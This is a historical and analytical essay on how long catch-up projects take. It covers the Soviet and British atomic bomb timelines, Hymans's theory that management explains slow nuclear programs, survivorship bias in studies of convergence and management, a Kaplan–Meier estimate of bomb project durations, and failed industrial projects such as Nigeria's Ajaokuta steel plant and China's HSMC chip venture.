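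Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies but are "not destiny", and that states lie on a spectrum between his two types. An exceptional manager such as Nie can hold off a meddling ruler for a time. He said the Chinese project did well when the faction around President Liu Shaoqi was dominant and badly when Mao's was. On motivation, he answered that Mao's interest in the bomb both helped and harmed the work.

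These answers are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test, because a historian who knows when a project prospered can usually find a reasonable official who was in favour at the time. The test also depends on how countries are classified. Fuhrmann grouped India with the neopatrimonial states because of its score on the index, while Hymans regards it as a rare developing country with strong legal-rational institutions. India set off a nuclear explosion ten years after starting its project, which supports the theory only if Hymans's classification is correct.

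The statistical evidence is thin. Hymans's book gave the correlation between government capacity and project performance as 0.77, but he corrected it to −0.57 in his reply to McAllister and colleagues. The minus sign presumably means that states with more capable governments needed fewer years. That correlation would account for about a third of the variation among at most 17 projects. Hymans calls the index very crude and relies on his case studies instead.

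Gaurav Kampani, then at Cornell University, challenged the most important of those cases. In his reading of the evidence, Saddam left his scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still achieved little. Jafar, a scientist himself, kept teams from sharing information and passed over a proven method of enriching uranium. Iraq was also short of technical staff and industry. Kampani also asked why Iraq succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons if Saddam's rule had ruined the bomb project.

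Hymans answered that Saddam had always threatened his scientists, and that political control became suffocating when Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over. He agreed with Kampani that neopatrimonial rule alone is not enough to make a project fail. He also welcomed comparing different technologies, but he did not explain why the missile work fared better. Missiles may have been easier to build, which would mean that bad management does the most harm to the hardest projects.

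The reviewers also disagreed with Hymans about foreign help. He argues that badly run projects gain little from it and that it sometimes sets them back, as it did in Yugoslavia. Fuhrmann could think of few other countries where help had backfired, and believed that more trained people would have improved the chances of Iraq, Iran and Libya. Libya fits his view poorly, because it bought a complete kit for an enrichment plant from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and inspectors later found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

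### Why bad management looks like bad engineering

In 1987 Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led Iraq's centrifuge team, how long it would take to get the first machine running. Obeidi thought two years, but he was afraid and said one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the rotor cracked on its first test run.

Iran's rotors broke because workers did not know the danger of handling them with bare hands, while Iraq's broke because of an order. The wreckage could look much the same, so anyone who saw only the broken Iraqi rotor would conclude that the Iraqis had not mastered centrifuges. A better textbook might have saved the Iranian rotors, but it would not have given Obeidi his two years.

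Kamel caused other delays that would look technical in a project's records. He made scientists repeat work that others had finished. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013) reports that he abruptly dropped the electromagnetic method of enriching uranium in favour of centrifuges. After such a switch, a laboratory spends months on experiments that mostly fail because the method is unfamiliar. The technical problems in its logbooks would be real, but the team might have avoided all of them by keeping the old method.

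Argentina wasted time because its ruler could not tell good science from bad. Juan Perón gave an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, a secret laboratory on an island, and in 1951 announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion. Richter had misread his experiment. He had no peer-reviewed publications, and Argentine physicists could have checked his results if Perón had asked them. Kampani sees this as a general danger of secret projects, because they exclude people who could tell a leader that he is being misled.

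Outsiders who judge a nuclear program by its equipment expect success too soon. Inspectors who entered Iraq in 1991 found large, well-stocked laboratories, and many observers concluded that a bomb had been months away. Hymans thinks a motivated team might have built one with the same equipment within a couple of years, but by then the staff were exhausted, cynical and divided. Most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s predicted that Iran would have a bomb by 2000, and later estimates moved the date to 2005, 2010 and 2015. Bad management may explain some of these wrong predictions, though Iran's leaders may also have chosen not to finish a bomb.

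Historians can also blame managers too readily. Dictators' archives contain foolish orders, which look more important once a project has failed. Comparing projects under the same ruler partly guards against this error. China's bomb succeeded while its submarine project stalled, and the Cultural Revolution struck only the submarine project in mid-course, which suggests that politics caused the delay. But Kampani notes that China's submarine-launched missile took nearly two decades and that progress remained slow after Mao's death, when the scientists were back at work. Some of that delay probably came from the difficulty of building the missile.

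## The Soviet atomic bomb, divided into its delays

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, almost eight years after Moscow received a British report saying such a bomb was feasible. Soviet leaders took about half of that time to make the project a priority, and a lack of uranium and of plants to process it held the project up for most of the other half. Spies probably saved a year or two, but from its first reactor onwards the project went no faster than the American one it was copying.

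### What the forecasters expected

General Leslie Groves had run the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. At a War Department meeting on 28 September 1945, he estimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build one and split the time by task. The science would take three years, assuming efficient administration and access to German scientists. The industrial problems would take five years with a major effort, or seven to ten at normal peacetime priority. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin quotes the notes of the meeting and treats the estimate as a ten-year forecast.

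Groves estimated that the delay would consist of three years of cognitive work, five years of physical work, and some extra years if the Soviet government gave the project only ordinary priority. It is unclear from the notes whether engineers could start on the plants before the physicists had finished. If they had to wait, even a major effort would not have produced the first bomb until 1953. If the two tasks overlapped completely, the date would have been 1950, one year after the actual first Soviet test.

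Most of the other American forecasts below come from Gordin, and the CIA's come from Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | By about 1955 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Groves, assuming complete Soviet secrecy | November 1945 | 1960–1965 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
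| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–1953 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
| CIA | August 1949 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

All of the forecasts predicted too late a date for the bomb. The CIA issued its last forecast five days before the test. Over the previous three years, its analysts had gradually moved towards the later end of their original range.

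Gordin points out that people with more secret information tended to give longer estimates. Groves knew, as most outsiders did not, that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. He was also an engineer who had built the Pentagon, and he thought the industrial work was the hard part. Many of the physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them as capable as the scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory.

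In Gordin's account, Groves correctly identified the main obstacles to the Soviet project, which were the shortage of uranium, the ruined heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy. His mistake was to estimate how fast a normal government could overcome them. Stalin could take resources from an impoverished population without facing unrest, and he could strip Central and Eastern Europe of factories. Gordin concludes that the physicists' estimates were closer because physics was the one part of the project that state terror could not speed up.

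This explains why Groves's estimates were too long, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why the physicists' estimates were nearly right. Bethe and Seitz considered industry, motives and access to uranium as well as science when they estimated five years. Espionage could also speed up the physics, even though terror could not. By 1945 Soviet scientists had already done some of the work for which Groves had allowed three years. He seems to have ignored espionage, although he knew more about it than the other forecasters did.

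The forecasts are also hard to score because few forecasters defined "having a bomb", which could mean a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. Gordin notes that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949.

### Four years, seven years or eight

A committee of British physicists wrote the feasibility report in July 1941. A Soviet spy in London passed it on, and it reached Moscow in October, but nobody acted on it. In Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the Stanford historian who wrote the standard history of the project, gives two reasons. The German army was driving towards Moscow, so a weapon that would take three years to build was not urgent, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the spies' information was a trap. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's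 book, cites a secret police officer who said Beria thought the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into spending heavily on work with no future.

The Americans had been slow to act on the same report. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the head of their uranium committee kept it filed away, without showing it to his scientists, until a physicist from the British programme flew over to ask why nobody had replied.

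On 28 September 1942 Stalin ordered a small project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. The physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge but struggled to recruit people during the war. As late as May 1945, he and Beria asked for only about 400 more people for his laboratory, although their spies had already told them a great deal about the American project.

Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. The bombing proved that an atomic bomb would work, which nobody could dismiss as disinformation, but it revealed little about how to build one that spies had not already reported. This knowledge therefore shortened the institutional part of the delay more than the cognitive part.

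The length of the delay depends on which of these dates starts the clock.

| Start of the clock | Time to the test in August 1949 |
|---|---|
| British report reaches Moscow, October 1941 | 7 years 10 months |
| Stalin orders a small project, September 1942 | 6 years 11 months |
| Crash programme begins, August 1945 | 4 years |

The catch-up delay was four years, counted from the start of the crash programme, since the 1942 order was only for a study. The 46 months between the report's arrival and the crash programme were mostly institutional delay, but a wiser government could not have avoided all of it, because the country was fighting for survival and had hardly any uranium.

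The Soviet Union took four years to build its bomb, which astonished the Americans but disappointed the Soviet leaders. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947. Beria had to tell Stalin that the project would miss that date, and it took roughly twice as long as planned.

### Where the four years went

The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, a metal that reactors make from uranium. The dates of the main steps divide the crash programme into four stages.

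| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| Decree to first experimental reactor, December 1946 | 16 months |
| To first reactor built to produce plutonium, June 1948 | 18 months |
| To first plutonium metal, April 1949 | 10 months |
| To test, August 1949 | 4 months |

Uranium was the project's main shortage during the first stage. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that in August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would get it. They had never prospected for it seriously, and the mine they knew of in Czechoslovakia would not yield much. They did not find large deposits until 1946, in the part of Germany they occupied. The Americans had bought ore from the Belgian Congo that was at least 50% uranium. Steury reports that Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2%, so miners had to dig up far more of it.

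In the next two stages the project waited for builders to finish the plants and for the plants to produce enough material. The bomb's design does not seem to have delayed the project. Yulii Khariton, who led the design work, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to be quick. Holloway adds that they would have started with a uranium bomb if enriched uranium had been available sooner, but the enrichment plants produced no weapons-grade uranium until 1951. If the choice of bomb depended on which material arrived first, the designers were probably waiting for the material.

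A comparison with the American project supports this. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, the first Soviet reactor started almost exactly four years after the first American one. The first Soviet test also came about four years after the first American test. The Americans took 31 months to go from their first reactor to a test, and the Soviet Union took 32. The gap did not close, even though the Soviet designers had a detailed description of the bomb and the Americans had to invent it.

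CIA analysts used this interval to estimate the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb, but they started counting too late. In June 1947 they thought the Soviet Union had at best a small pilot reactor, like the American one of December 1942. They assumed that in the worst case the Soviet project would now move at the American pace and produce a bomb in January 1950, 31 months after their report. But the Soviet reactor had started in December 1946, and 31 months from then was late July 1949, about a month before the test.

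The length of the American timetable fitted the Soviet project well, although Steury criticizes the analysts for using it because it ignored what the Soviet Union had gained from spies, German scientists and the certainty that a bomb would work. The analysts' larger error was in the starting date, and they had received evidence that the project was further along than they thought. A source in an East German factory reported huge shipments to the Soviet Union of a chemical used to make uranium metal. The shipments implied that the country had far more uranium than the analysts believed, but the analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys instead.

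The match between 31 and 32 months may be partly a coincidence. One explanation is that nobody could have built and run the plants much faster, however much they knew. The other is that stolen knowledge did save time, but poor ore and a ruined economy offset the saving. If the first is right, a rich follower with the same documents would also have needed about two and a half years from its first reactor, but under the second it could have been quicker. Gordin notes that no later country has built a bomb in less time than the Manhattan Project took, which favours the first explanation, though few of those countries had anything like American resources.

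### What the spies saved

Ord says historians often credit Soviet espionage with saving one to two years. The two-year estimate comes from the historian Richard Rhodes, who based it mainly on when Soviet scientists learned they could use plutonium. Their spies told them this in March 1943. Without spies, they would have had to wait until August 1945, when the American government published an official account of its project.

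That is a head start of 29 months, but Kurchatov could not use all of it because he had a small staff and very little uranium for most of that time. He did use some of it, working on the design of the experimental reactor from 1943. But if he had a usable design before he had the uranium, part of the time the spies saved did not shorten the project. The 29 months are therefore an upper limit on what the early news about plutonium saved, and the true figure was probably lower.

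Carnegie Quarterly gives a somewhat higher estimate: the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. Its reasons are that Soviet physicists had made good progress before the German invasion and later developed the hydrogen bomb independently. This is good evidence that they would have succeeded without spies, but it does little to show whether they would have needed one extra year or three.

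The same evidence shows that the stolen documents were useful because Soviet scientists could already understand them. Kurchatov could follow the physics in the British report, so he saw that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought. A novice would have to build this absorptive capacity first.

Secrecy reduced the value of the documents. Kurchatov was not allowed to tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, so he suggested promising ideas at seminars and let them do the research again. Khariton's team also had to check the stolen description of the bomb, because its source, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, might have been wrong or lying. But the team could do this while others were still building the plants, so the repeated work may not have delayed the test.

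### Uranium, repairs and labour

Soviet officials went to Germany in May 1945 to look for nuclear materials. Khariton and a colleague found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt and shipped it home. According to Khariton, Kurchatov said the uranium saved a year in building the first reactor.

The estimate is second-hand, but Kurchatov was in a good position to make it. It is less clear that the find brought the bomb forward by a year. Holloway says Kurchatov meant a year saved on the experimental reactor of December 1946, while Ord says the year was saved on the first reactor for producing plutonium. If the plutonium reactor was held up by the construction of its building or by the supply of ore from the mines, finishing the experimental reactor a year earlier would have brought the bomb test forward by less than a year.

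Adding the year saved by the uranium to the one or two years saved by spying would probably overstate the total time saved. Suppose that, without either, the project had needed an extra year to find uranium and an extra 18 months to work out the reactor. Miners could have searched while physicists calculated, so the first reactor would have been 18 months late rather than 30.

The reactor that produced the plutonium also caused a delay. Holloway said in his interview that its operators had to close it for a year, but *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) puts the closure at about three months. The reactor first ran on 10 June 1948. By January 1949 it was leaking so often that its managers stopped it for a major repair, and it was running again on 26 March.

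Diakov's dates are more credible. The bomb test came less than 15 months after the reactor first started, so a year-long closure would have left the reactor running for under three months before the test. The repair may also have delayed the test by less time than it took. Chemists had their first plutonium metal on 16 April, only three weeks after the restart, so they presumably used material produced before the closure.

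The workforce gives some idea of the size of each job. Soviet records for 1951 list more than 600,000 people.

| Work | People in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany | 200,000 |
| Prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union | Over 100,000 |
| Construction | Over 200,000 |
| Weapons laboratory, enrichment, plutonium and similar work | About 100,000 |

About half of these people were searching for or mining uranium, and another third worked in construction. The Soviet figures come from two years after the test, when the programme was still growing, so they overstate the effort behind the first bomb. The CIA estimated that the programme employed up to 460,000 people in 1950. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 at its peak.

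These shares of labour, like shares of cost, do not measure how long each part of the work took. But American spending also went mostly to industry. In Ord's breakdown, 80% went to the two main production sites and 8% to Los Alamos and other research and development.

### Britain took longer with better teachers

Soviet scientists had documents about the American bomb, but British scientists had helped to build it. They had worked at Los Alamos, on uranium enrichment in the United States, and on reactors at a joint laboratory in Montreal. William Penney, who later led the design of the British bomb, had been at Los Alamos. Britain was also a partner in the trust that had bought up the world's uranium.

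In August 1946 a new American law ended technical cooperation with Britain, and British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before. On 8 January 1947 British ministers decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested it five years and nine months later, on 3 October 1952.

| Country | Decision to first reactor | First reactor to test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
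| United States | 3 months | 31 months | 34 months |
| Soviet Union | 16 months | 32 months | 48 months |
| Britain | 7 months | 62 months | 69 months |

The American times in this table start in September 1942, when Groves took over and the project got top priority. The times to the first reactor are not very informative, because all three countries had worked on reactors before the decision. The middle column is a better comparison, and it shows that Britain took twice as long as the others.

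Britain was slower than the Soviet Union at both building plants and using them. Its first plutonium production reactor started 45 months after the decision, compared with 34 months in the Soviet Union. Britain then needed another 24 months to reach a test, while the Soviet Union needed 15, even with the repair.

A lack of know-how probably doesn't explain most of this gap, since British scientists had more direct experience than their Soviet counterparts. Britain had far less labour and money than the United States, and it ran the project as a civilian programme with staff on Civil Service pay. In the Soviet Union the bomb came before almost everything else. The dates can't show how much of Britain's extra time came from a lack of resources and how much from lower priority. The American cut-off may also have delayed Britain somewhat, because people remember principles better than the details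 of a plant.

### How much depended on terror

Prisoners mined uranium in Central Asia and built the plutonium reactor's building, and few of the miners were freed even after serving their sentences. Forced labour probably shortened the stages that depended on the number of workers. But the Americans had gone from first reactor to bomb test just as fast with paid workers. They also had better ore, machinery and factories, so terror may have made up for a lack of wealth, and the comparison gives no evidence that a rich country would have needed it.

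Fear also harmed the project. When the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov showed Beria some plutonium, Beria asked how he could know that it was plutonium. Pyotr Kapitsa, a leading physicist, complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but not read the score, and by mid-1946 Kapitsa was off the project. Still, the damage was less than Hymans's theory of meddling rulers would predict, perhaps partly because Beria generally protected his scientists while they were useful. *The New York Review of Books* reports that he had a list of scientists to arrest if the test failed, but Holloway doubts the story because nobody has ever found such a list.

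The Soviet project's durations are a poor guide to other projects. Few followers can put hundreds of thousands of people to work on one product, and few have spies inside the leader's laboratory. Most products don't need a raw material that a rival has deliberately bought up. Durations differed even among bomb projects. The British one took 21 months longer than the Soviet one, although it started with more experienced people.

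These obstacles may matter in the same order elsewhere. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists money and institutions that can manage large construction projects as requirements for a bomb, along with scientists and materials. The Soviet Union had the scientists by 1941 and a good description of the bomb by 1945, but it still needed Stalin's decision and then four years of mining and building.

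## Why the famous fast cases mislead

The Soviet bomb and Samsung's memory chips are famous partly because they worked. People write fewer books about failed attempts, so averaging the well-known cases makes catching up look faster and more likely than it is. Nuclear weapons projects give a rough idea of how large this error can be, because scholars have listed the failures too. The successful projects took a median of 7.5 years. Including the abandoned and unfinished ones raises the estimate to about 15 years.

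### Countries chosen because they became rich

*Survivorship bias* is the error of judging a kind of project from its successes because the failures are missing from the record. A well-known example in economics is Baumol's (1986) *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare*, which compared output per hour of work in 16 industrial countries in 1870 with how fast it grew until 1979. The countries that started lowest grew fastest. In 1870 Australia, then the leader, produced about eight times as much per hour as Japan. By 1979 the United States led, and it produced only about twice as much per hour as Japan. The starting level alone accounted for 88% of the variation in growth, though Baumol warned readers not to take the close fit too seriously.

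The figures came from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who had set out to study countries that developed successfully. De Long (1987), in *Have Productivity Levels Converged?*, pointed out that choosing countries this way all but guaranteed the result. If every country on a list is rich today, the ones that were poor in 1870 must have grown fastest. A country that looked promising in 1870 and then stagnated would be left out. The list included Norway, Canada and Italy, but not Spain, Argentina or Ireland.

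De Long therefore chose countries by their wealth in 1870, taking those at least as rich as Finland, the second-poorest of Maddison's 16. That removed Japan and added Argentina, Chile, East Germany, Ireland, New Zealand, Portugal and Spain. The additions would have seemed reasonable to investors at the time. By 1913 the British and French had invested £54 per inhabitant in Argentina and £26 in Chile, compared with £8 in the United States and about £1 in Japan.

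Among Maddison's 16 countries, the spread of incomes in 1979 was only 35% of what it had been in 1870. Among De Long's 22, it was slightly wider than in 1870. But De Long's simplest regression still showed some convergence among the 22. A country twice as rich as another in 1870 was on average about 35% richer in 1979, whereas in Maddison's sample it had no lead left. De Long then allowed for errors in the 1870 figures, which create false convergence because an income estimated too low in 1870 makes later growth look too high. Under his central assumption about the size of those errors, the convergence disappeared.

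Baumol had expected the objection, which the economist Paul Romer had already raised. He tested it on a larger set of countries, those that were richest in 1950 or 1960, and found that they still converged by 1980, though less than his original 16. Both findings can be right, since Western Europe and Japan caught up unusually fast after the Second World War.

These studies measure national income, not the time needed to make a product, but they matter for any history of catching up that relies on Japan. De Long remarks that the Japanese miracle is a miracle largely because there was little sign of it in 1870. Japan is a good place to study how a poor country learned to use machines, but a forecaster in 1870 would probably have studied Argentina instead.

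### Why bold projects look good afterwards

Survivorship bias also distorts beliefs about which methods work. Jerker Denrell argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that risky practices can appear to improve performance among surviving organizations even if they make no difference overall. Krakovsky (2004), describing his work, explains that risky strategies tend to end very well or very badly, and that the firms that fare badly close or change course.

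Suppose 100 firms set out to copy the same product. Fifty build a pilot line first, and all of them reach production in six years. The other 50 skip the pilot line and order all their equipment at once. Half of these reach production in three years, and the other half go bankrupt because their machines don't work together. A researcher who visits the 75 surviving plants will correctly find that firms without a pilot line took half as long, but a firm that copied them would have an even chance of going bankrupt.

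Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker praised them for persisting after early failures and winning support from sceptics, and Denrell thought that people also need those qualities to fail on a large scale. If Samsung had run out of money during its years of losses on memory chips, business schools would probably teach the same decisions as an example of recklessness.

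### Seventeen attempts to build a bomb

Hymans listed 17 countries that decided to build nuclear weapons and how many years each took to succeed or give up. He usually counted the first successful test as success, but he made an exception for countries that deployed weapons without one.

| Country | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | Succeeded after 3 years |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | Succeeded after 4 |
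| Britain | 1946 | Succeeded after 6 |
| France | 1954 | Succeeded after 6 |
| China | 1955 | Succeeded after 9 |
| Israel | 1958 | Succeeded after 15 |
| India | 1964 | Succeeded after 10 |
| Libya | 1970 | Gave up after 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | Gave up after 8 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Succeeded after 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | Succeeded after 5 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Gave up after 13 |
| Brazil | 1978 | Gave up after 12 |
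| North Korea | 1980 | Succeeded after 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Gave up after 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | Undecided after 26 |
| Syria | 2001 | Gave up after 6 |

All seven projects begun before 1970 succeeded, but only three of the ten begun later did. A forecaster in 1970 would have seen that five projects had finished, in 5.6 years on average, two were still running and none had been abandoned. It would have been natural to expect the next ten to go at least as well. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find it difficult to make a bomb.

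Some experts were still as confident decades later. Hymans quotes a 2009 book by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, who both worked in the American nuclear establishment. They thought any well-industrialized country with the will and the money could build a bomb in under three years, and gave Brazil as an example. No country on the list was that quick. Brazil gave up after 12 years, though Reed and Stillman presumably meant the richer Brazil of 2009.

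The durations are approximate. France took just over five years, from a decision on 26 December 1954 to a test on 13 February 1960, but the list gives six because it subtracts 1954 from 1960. India's ten years make it look faster than it was relative to the others, because it was the only country that already had separated plutonium or enriched uranium when it began. North Korea's 29 years end in 2009 because Hymans regards its 2006 test as a failure.

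Yugoslavia's place on the list shows how failures can drop out of a data set. The researchers whose data Hymans used had recorded it as merely exploring nuclear weapons, apparently because the project never amounted to anything. Hymans put it back on the list because Tito had directly ordered a bomb. If scholars count an attempt as serious only when it makes progress, they will overstate how often serious attempts succeed.

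### Counting the projects that did not finish

The ten successful projects took a median of 7.5 years. Dropping the other seven wastes information, such as the fact that Libya tried for 33 years without succeeding. But Libya and Iran can't be included in an average, because they are censored cases, with no completion time.

The *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a trial early, deals with this problem. It follows the projects by age and asks, at each age when one succeeded, what share of those still running did not:

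**share still unsuccessful = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …**

*n* is the number of projects still running just before a success, and *d* is the number that succeed at that age. In year 3 all 17 projects are running and one succeeds, so the share that has not yet succeeded is 16/17, or 94%. In year 4 one of the remaining 16 succeeds, and the share falls to 94% × 15/16, or 88%. Abandoning a project does not change the share, but the project is no longer counted in *n* at the next success.

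| Years since start | Still running | Succeed | Multiply by | Share still unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 1 | 16/17 | 94% |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 15/16 | 88% |
| 5 | 15 | 1 | 14/15 | 82% |
| 6 | 14 | 2 | 12/14 | 71% |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 64% |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 56% |
| 15 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 44% |
| 18 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 33% |
| 29 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 17% |

Between years 6 and 9, the number of programs still running falls from 14 to 10, because Britain and France have succeeded and Syria and South Korea have given up. Iraq gave up at the same age that China succeeded, and by convention it still counts as running at that point. The median is 15 years, the first age at which the share falls to half or below.

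So judging by the successes alone makes the typical project look twice as fast as this estimate does. The exact ratio is unreliable because, with so few projects, the usual 95% range for the median runs from 6 to 29 years. However, some changes to the list have little or no effect on the estimate. Leaving out the United States, which had nobody to catch up with, raises the median among the successes to nine years but leaves this estimate at 15. Counting North Korea as successful in 1993, when American intelligence thought it probably had a weapon, would lower the estimate to 13. Nothing Iran did after Hymans's data ended can change it.

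For the ten projects begun since 1970, the same calculation gives a median of 29 years. That number depends entirely on North Korea succeeding when only its project and Libya's were still running, so it supports little more than the conclusion that a typical project takes a long time, if it succeeds at all.

### Why even 15 years may be too short

The method assumes that a project that stopped had the same prospects as those that continued. Governments tend to abandon projects that are going badly, so the assumption is less reasonable here than for a patient who leaves a medical trial because she has moved to another city. Yugoslavia had lost the specialists it needed, and Libya had left much of its enrichment equipment in packing crates, so judging these two projects by the ones that continued overstates their prospects.

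A harsher calculation assumes that none of the six abandoned projects would ever have succeeded. On that assumption, it took 18 years, the time Pakistan needed, for half of the 17 projects to produce a bomb. The 15-year figure estimates how long the typical project would take if nobody gave up. An investor or an intelligence agency usually wants the 18-year figure, which counts abandoned projects as failures.

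Syria may be an exception, because a project is more likely to draw an air raid like Israel's when it is making progress. Removing a promising project makes the estimate too long rather than too short, but one such case among six probably doesn't outweigh the others.

### A steelworks that has taken fifty years

Nobody has compiled a list of civilian attempts as complete as Hymans's. Individual failures can't show how common failure is, but they are examples of what the averages leave out. Nigeria's steelworks at Ajaokuta, on the River Niger, is one of the largest of these failures.

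*Causations of failure in megaprojects* (Olatunji, 2018) traces the idea for Nigeria's Ajaokuta steel plant to 1958. The government appointed the first technical team in 1971 and in June 1976 signed a $1 billion contract for a plant due to start production in 1980 or soon after. Construction began only in 1979, according to African Business' *Nigeria's Ajaokuta steel plant* (2016). By February 1980 the price had risen to $12.7 billion. The government officially opened the plant in 1985, when most of it was unfinished. S&P Global reports that it was said to be almost complete by the mid-1990s, but according to allAfrica's *Ajaokuta Steel Complex* (2026), it has cost $8 billion to $10 billion without producing a single commercial sheet of steel.

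The technology was old and the Soviet Union was willing to supply it, so little of the delay came from having to understand it. Politicians chose a site that was 266 and 370 kilometres from the iron ore deposits and 242 kilometres from the coal, although a site nearer the mines could have been within about 50 kilometres of both. British and American experts had warned that Nigeria lacked the skills and infrastructure. Olatunji says a steelworks on a new site usually needs 15 to 20 years of preparation, but impatient leaders allowed only a couple. Managers learned how good the ore was only after the preliminary studies were over, when thousands of Nigerians had already finished their training. In this case knowledge was missing, but the government could have obtained it with an earlier survey.

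Then the money ran out, and work stopped when payments to the contractor ended. An engineer who had trained for the plant told Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, that policy changes and austerity also delayed the project. Later governments brought in an Indian company, Global Steel, and then cancelled its concession. Akinwale's *The real reasons Itakpe and Ajaokuta steel companies are lying fallow* describes how the legal battle kept the plant locked for eight years, until August 2016. Modern Ghana's *Ajaokuta steel complex* puts the final settlement, in 2022, at about $496 million.

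Nigeria is still trying to revive the Ajaokuta steel plant. In July 2026 the government expected to sign a revival deal with a Chinese company by the end of the year (Usim, 2026, *FG nears $2bn Ajaokuta Steel revival deal with Chinese investor*). In November a presidential candidate, Atiku Abubakar, promised to revive the plant if elected (Orji, 2026, *Atiku promises to revive Ajaokuta steel mill*). Ajaokuta is therefore a censored case, because the effort is still going on 50 years after the contract.

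The Guardian Nigeria's *Steel Industry Debacle* describes two lesser-known Nigerian plants, Delta and Osogbo, that suffered from poor management and neglect. Olatunji says the other countries that began steel projects at the same time as Nigeria abandoned theirs, and those projects appear even less in histories of industrial catch-up.

### A chip plant that never made a chip

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC, failed much faster. Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China’s $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021) gives the main dates. HSMC's founders registered the company in November 2017 and planned to invest 128 billion yuan in making some of the most advanced chips in China, but 112.3 billion yuan of that never arrived. A court froze HSMC's land rights in late 2019 during a dispute with a building firm. The local government took over the company in November 2020, and in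 February 2021 HSMC told its remaining staff to resign.

Much of what HSMC did would have looked shrewd if the company had succeeded. It hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, who attracted other experienced engineers. It bought an advanced lithography machine from ASML, and its founders saved time by copying the drawings of an old TSMC factory. Samsung had entered the memory chip business in much the same way.

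Part of the difference was that HSMC's founders were frauds. An investigation by the Chinese news site 36Kr, translated in Boyd's *Billion Dollar Heist*, found that none of them had worked in the chip industry and that one had only been to primary school. A consulting firm run by the director's younger brother siphoned off money. A month after holding a ceremony to welcome its ASML machine, HSMC mortgaged it for 580 million yuan.

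The local officials who put up the money were themselves misled by survivorship bias. Another district of Wuhan had backed a successful memory-chip company, and they wanted one too. Failures were harder to see than that company's plant across the river, because local governments often prefer to absorb such losses quietly.

More than ten prominent state-backed chip projects in China collapsed within about two years, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's semiconductors*. VerWey's construction times exclude such plants. They are still a fair guide to how long a chip plant takes to build if its owner finishes it, but an official deciding whether to pay for one also needs to know how often plants are left unfinished.

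### Whether fast successes show the technical minimum

Ajaokuta and HSMC failed mostly because of money, politics and management, and Hymans blames management for the slow bomb projects. One could therefore defend the famous fast cases as evidence of how long the technical work takes. If institutions cause most failures, ignoring the failures would distort only estimates of how long a typical project takes.

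The defence is partly right. The Soviet Union went from a crash programme to a bomb in four years, so that speed was possible, however we came to hear of it and however many projects failed elsewhere. Since no project runs perfectly, the minimum time for a country with the same resources and help from spies may be even shorter.

But when a project ends early, we can't tell how it would have fared in the technical stages it never reached. One HSMC engineer told the South China Morning Post that the team had lacked only money and could otherwise have been in production by then. An expert who surveyed the building for the company thought it would be scrap within two years. The floor was uneven, and the ceiling was too low for the lithography machine. Even with a sound building, the engineers would have had to raise the yield, and nobody knows whether they could have done so.

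Early institutional failures can therefore make the technology look easier than it is. In a hypothetical group of 100 projects, 60 run out of money in their second year, and 20 of the other 40 give up in their fifth because they can't make the product work. Technical problems caused only a quarter of the 80 failures, but they stopped half of the projects that lasted long enough to face them.

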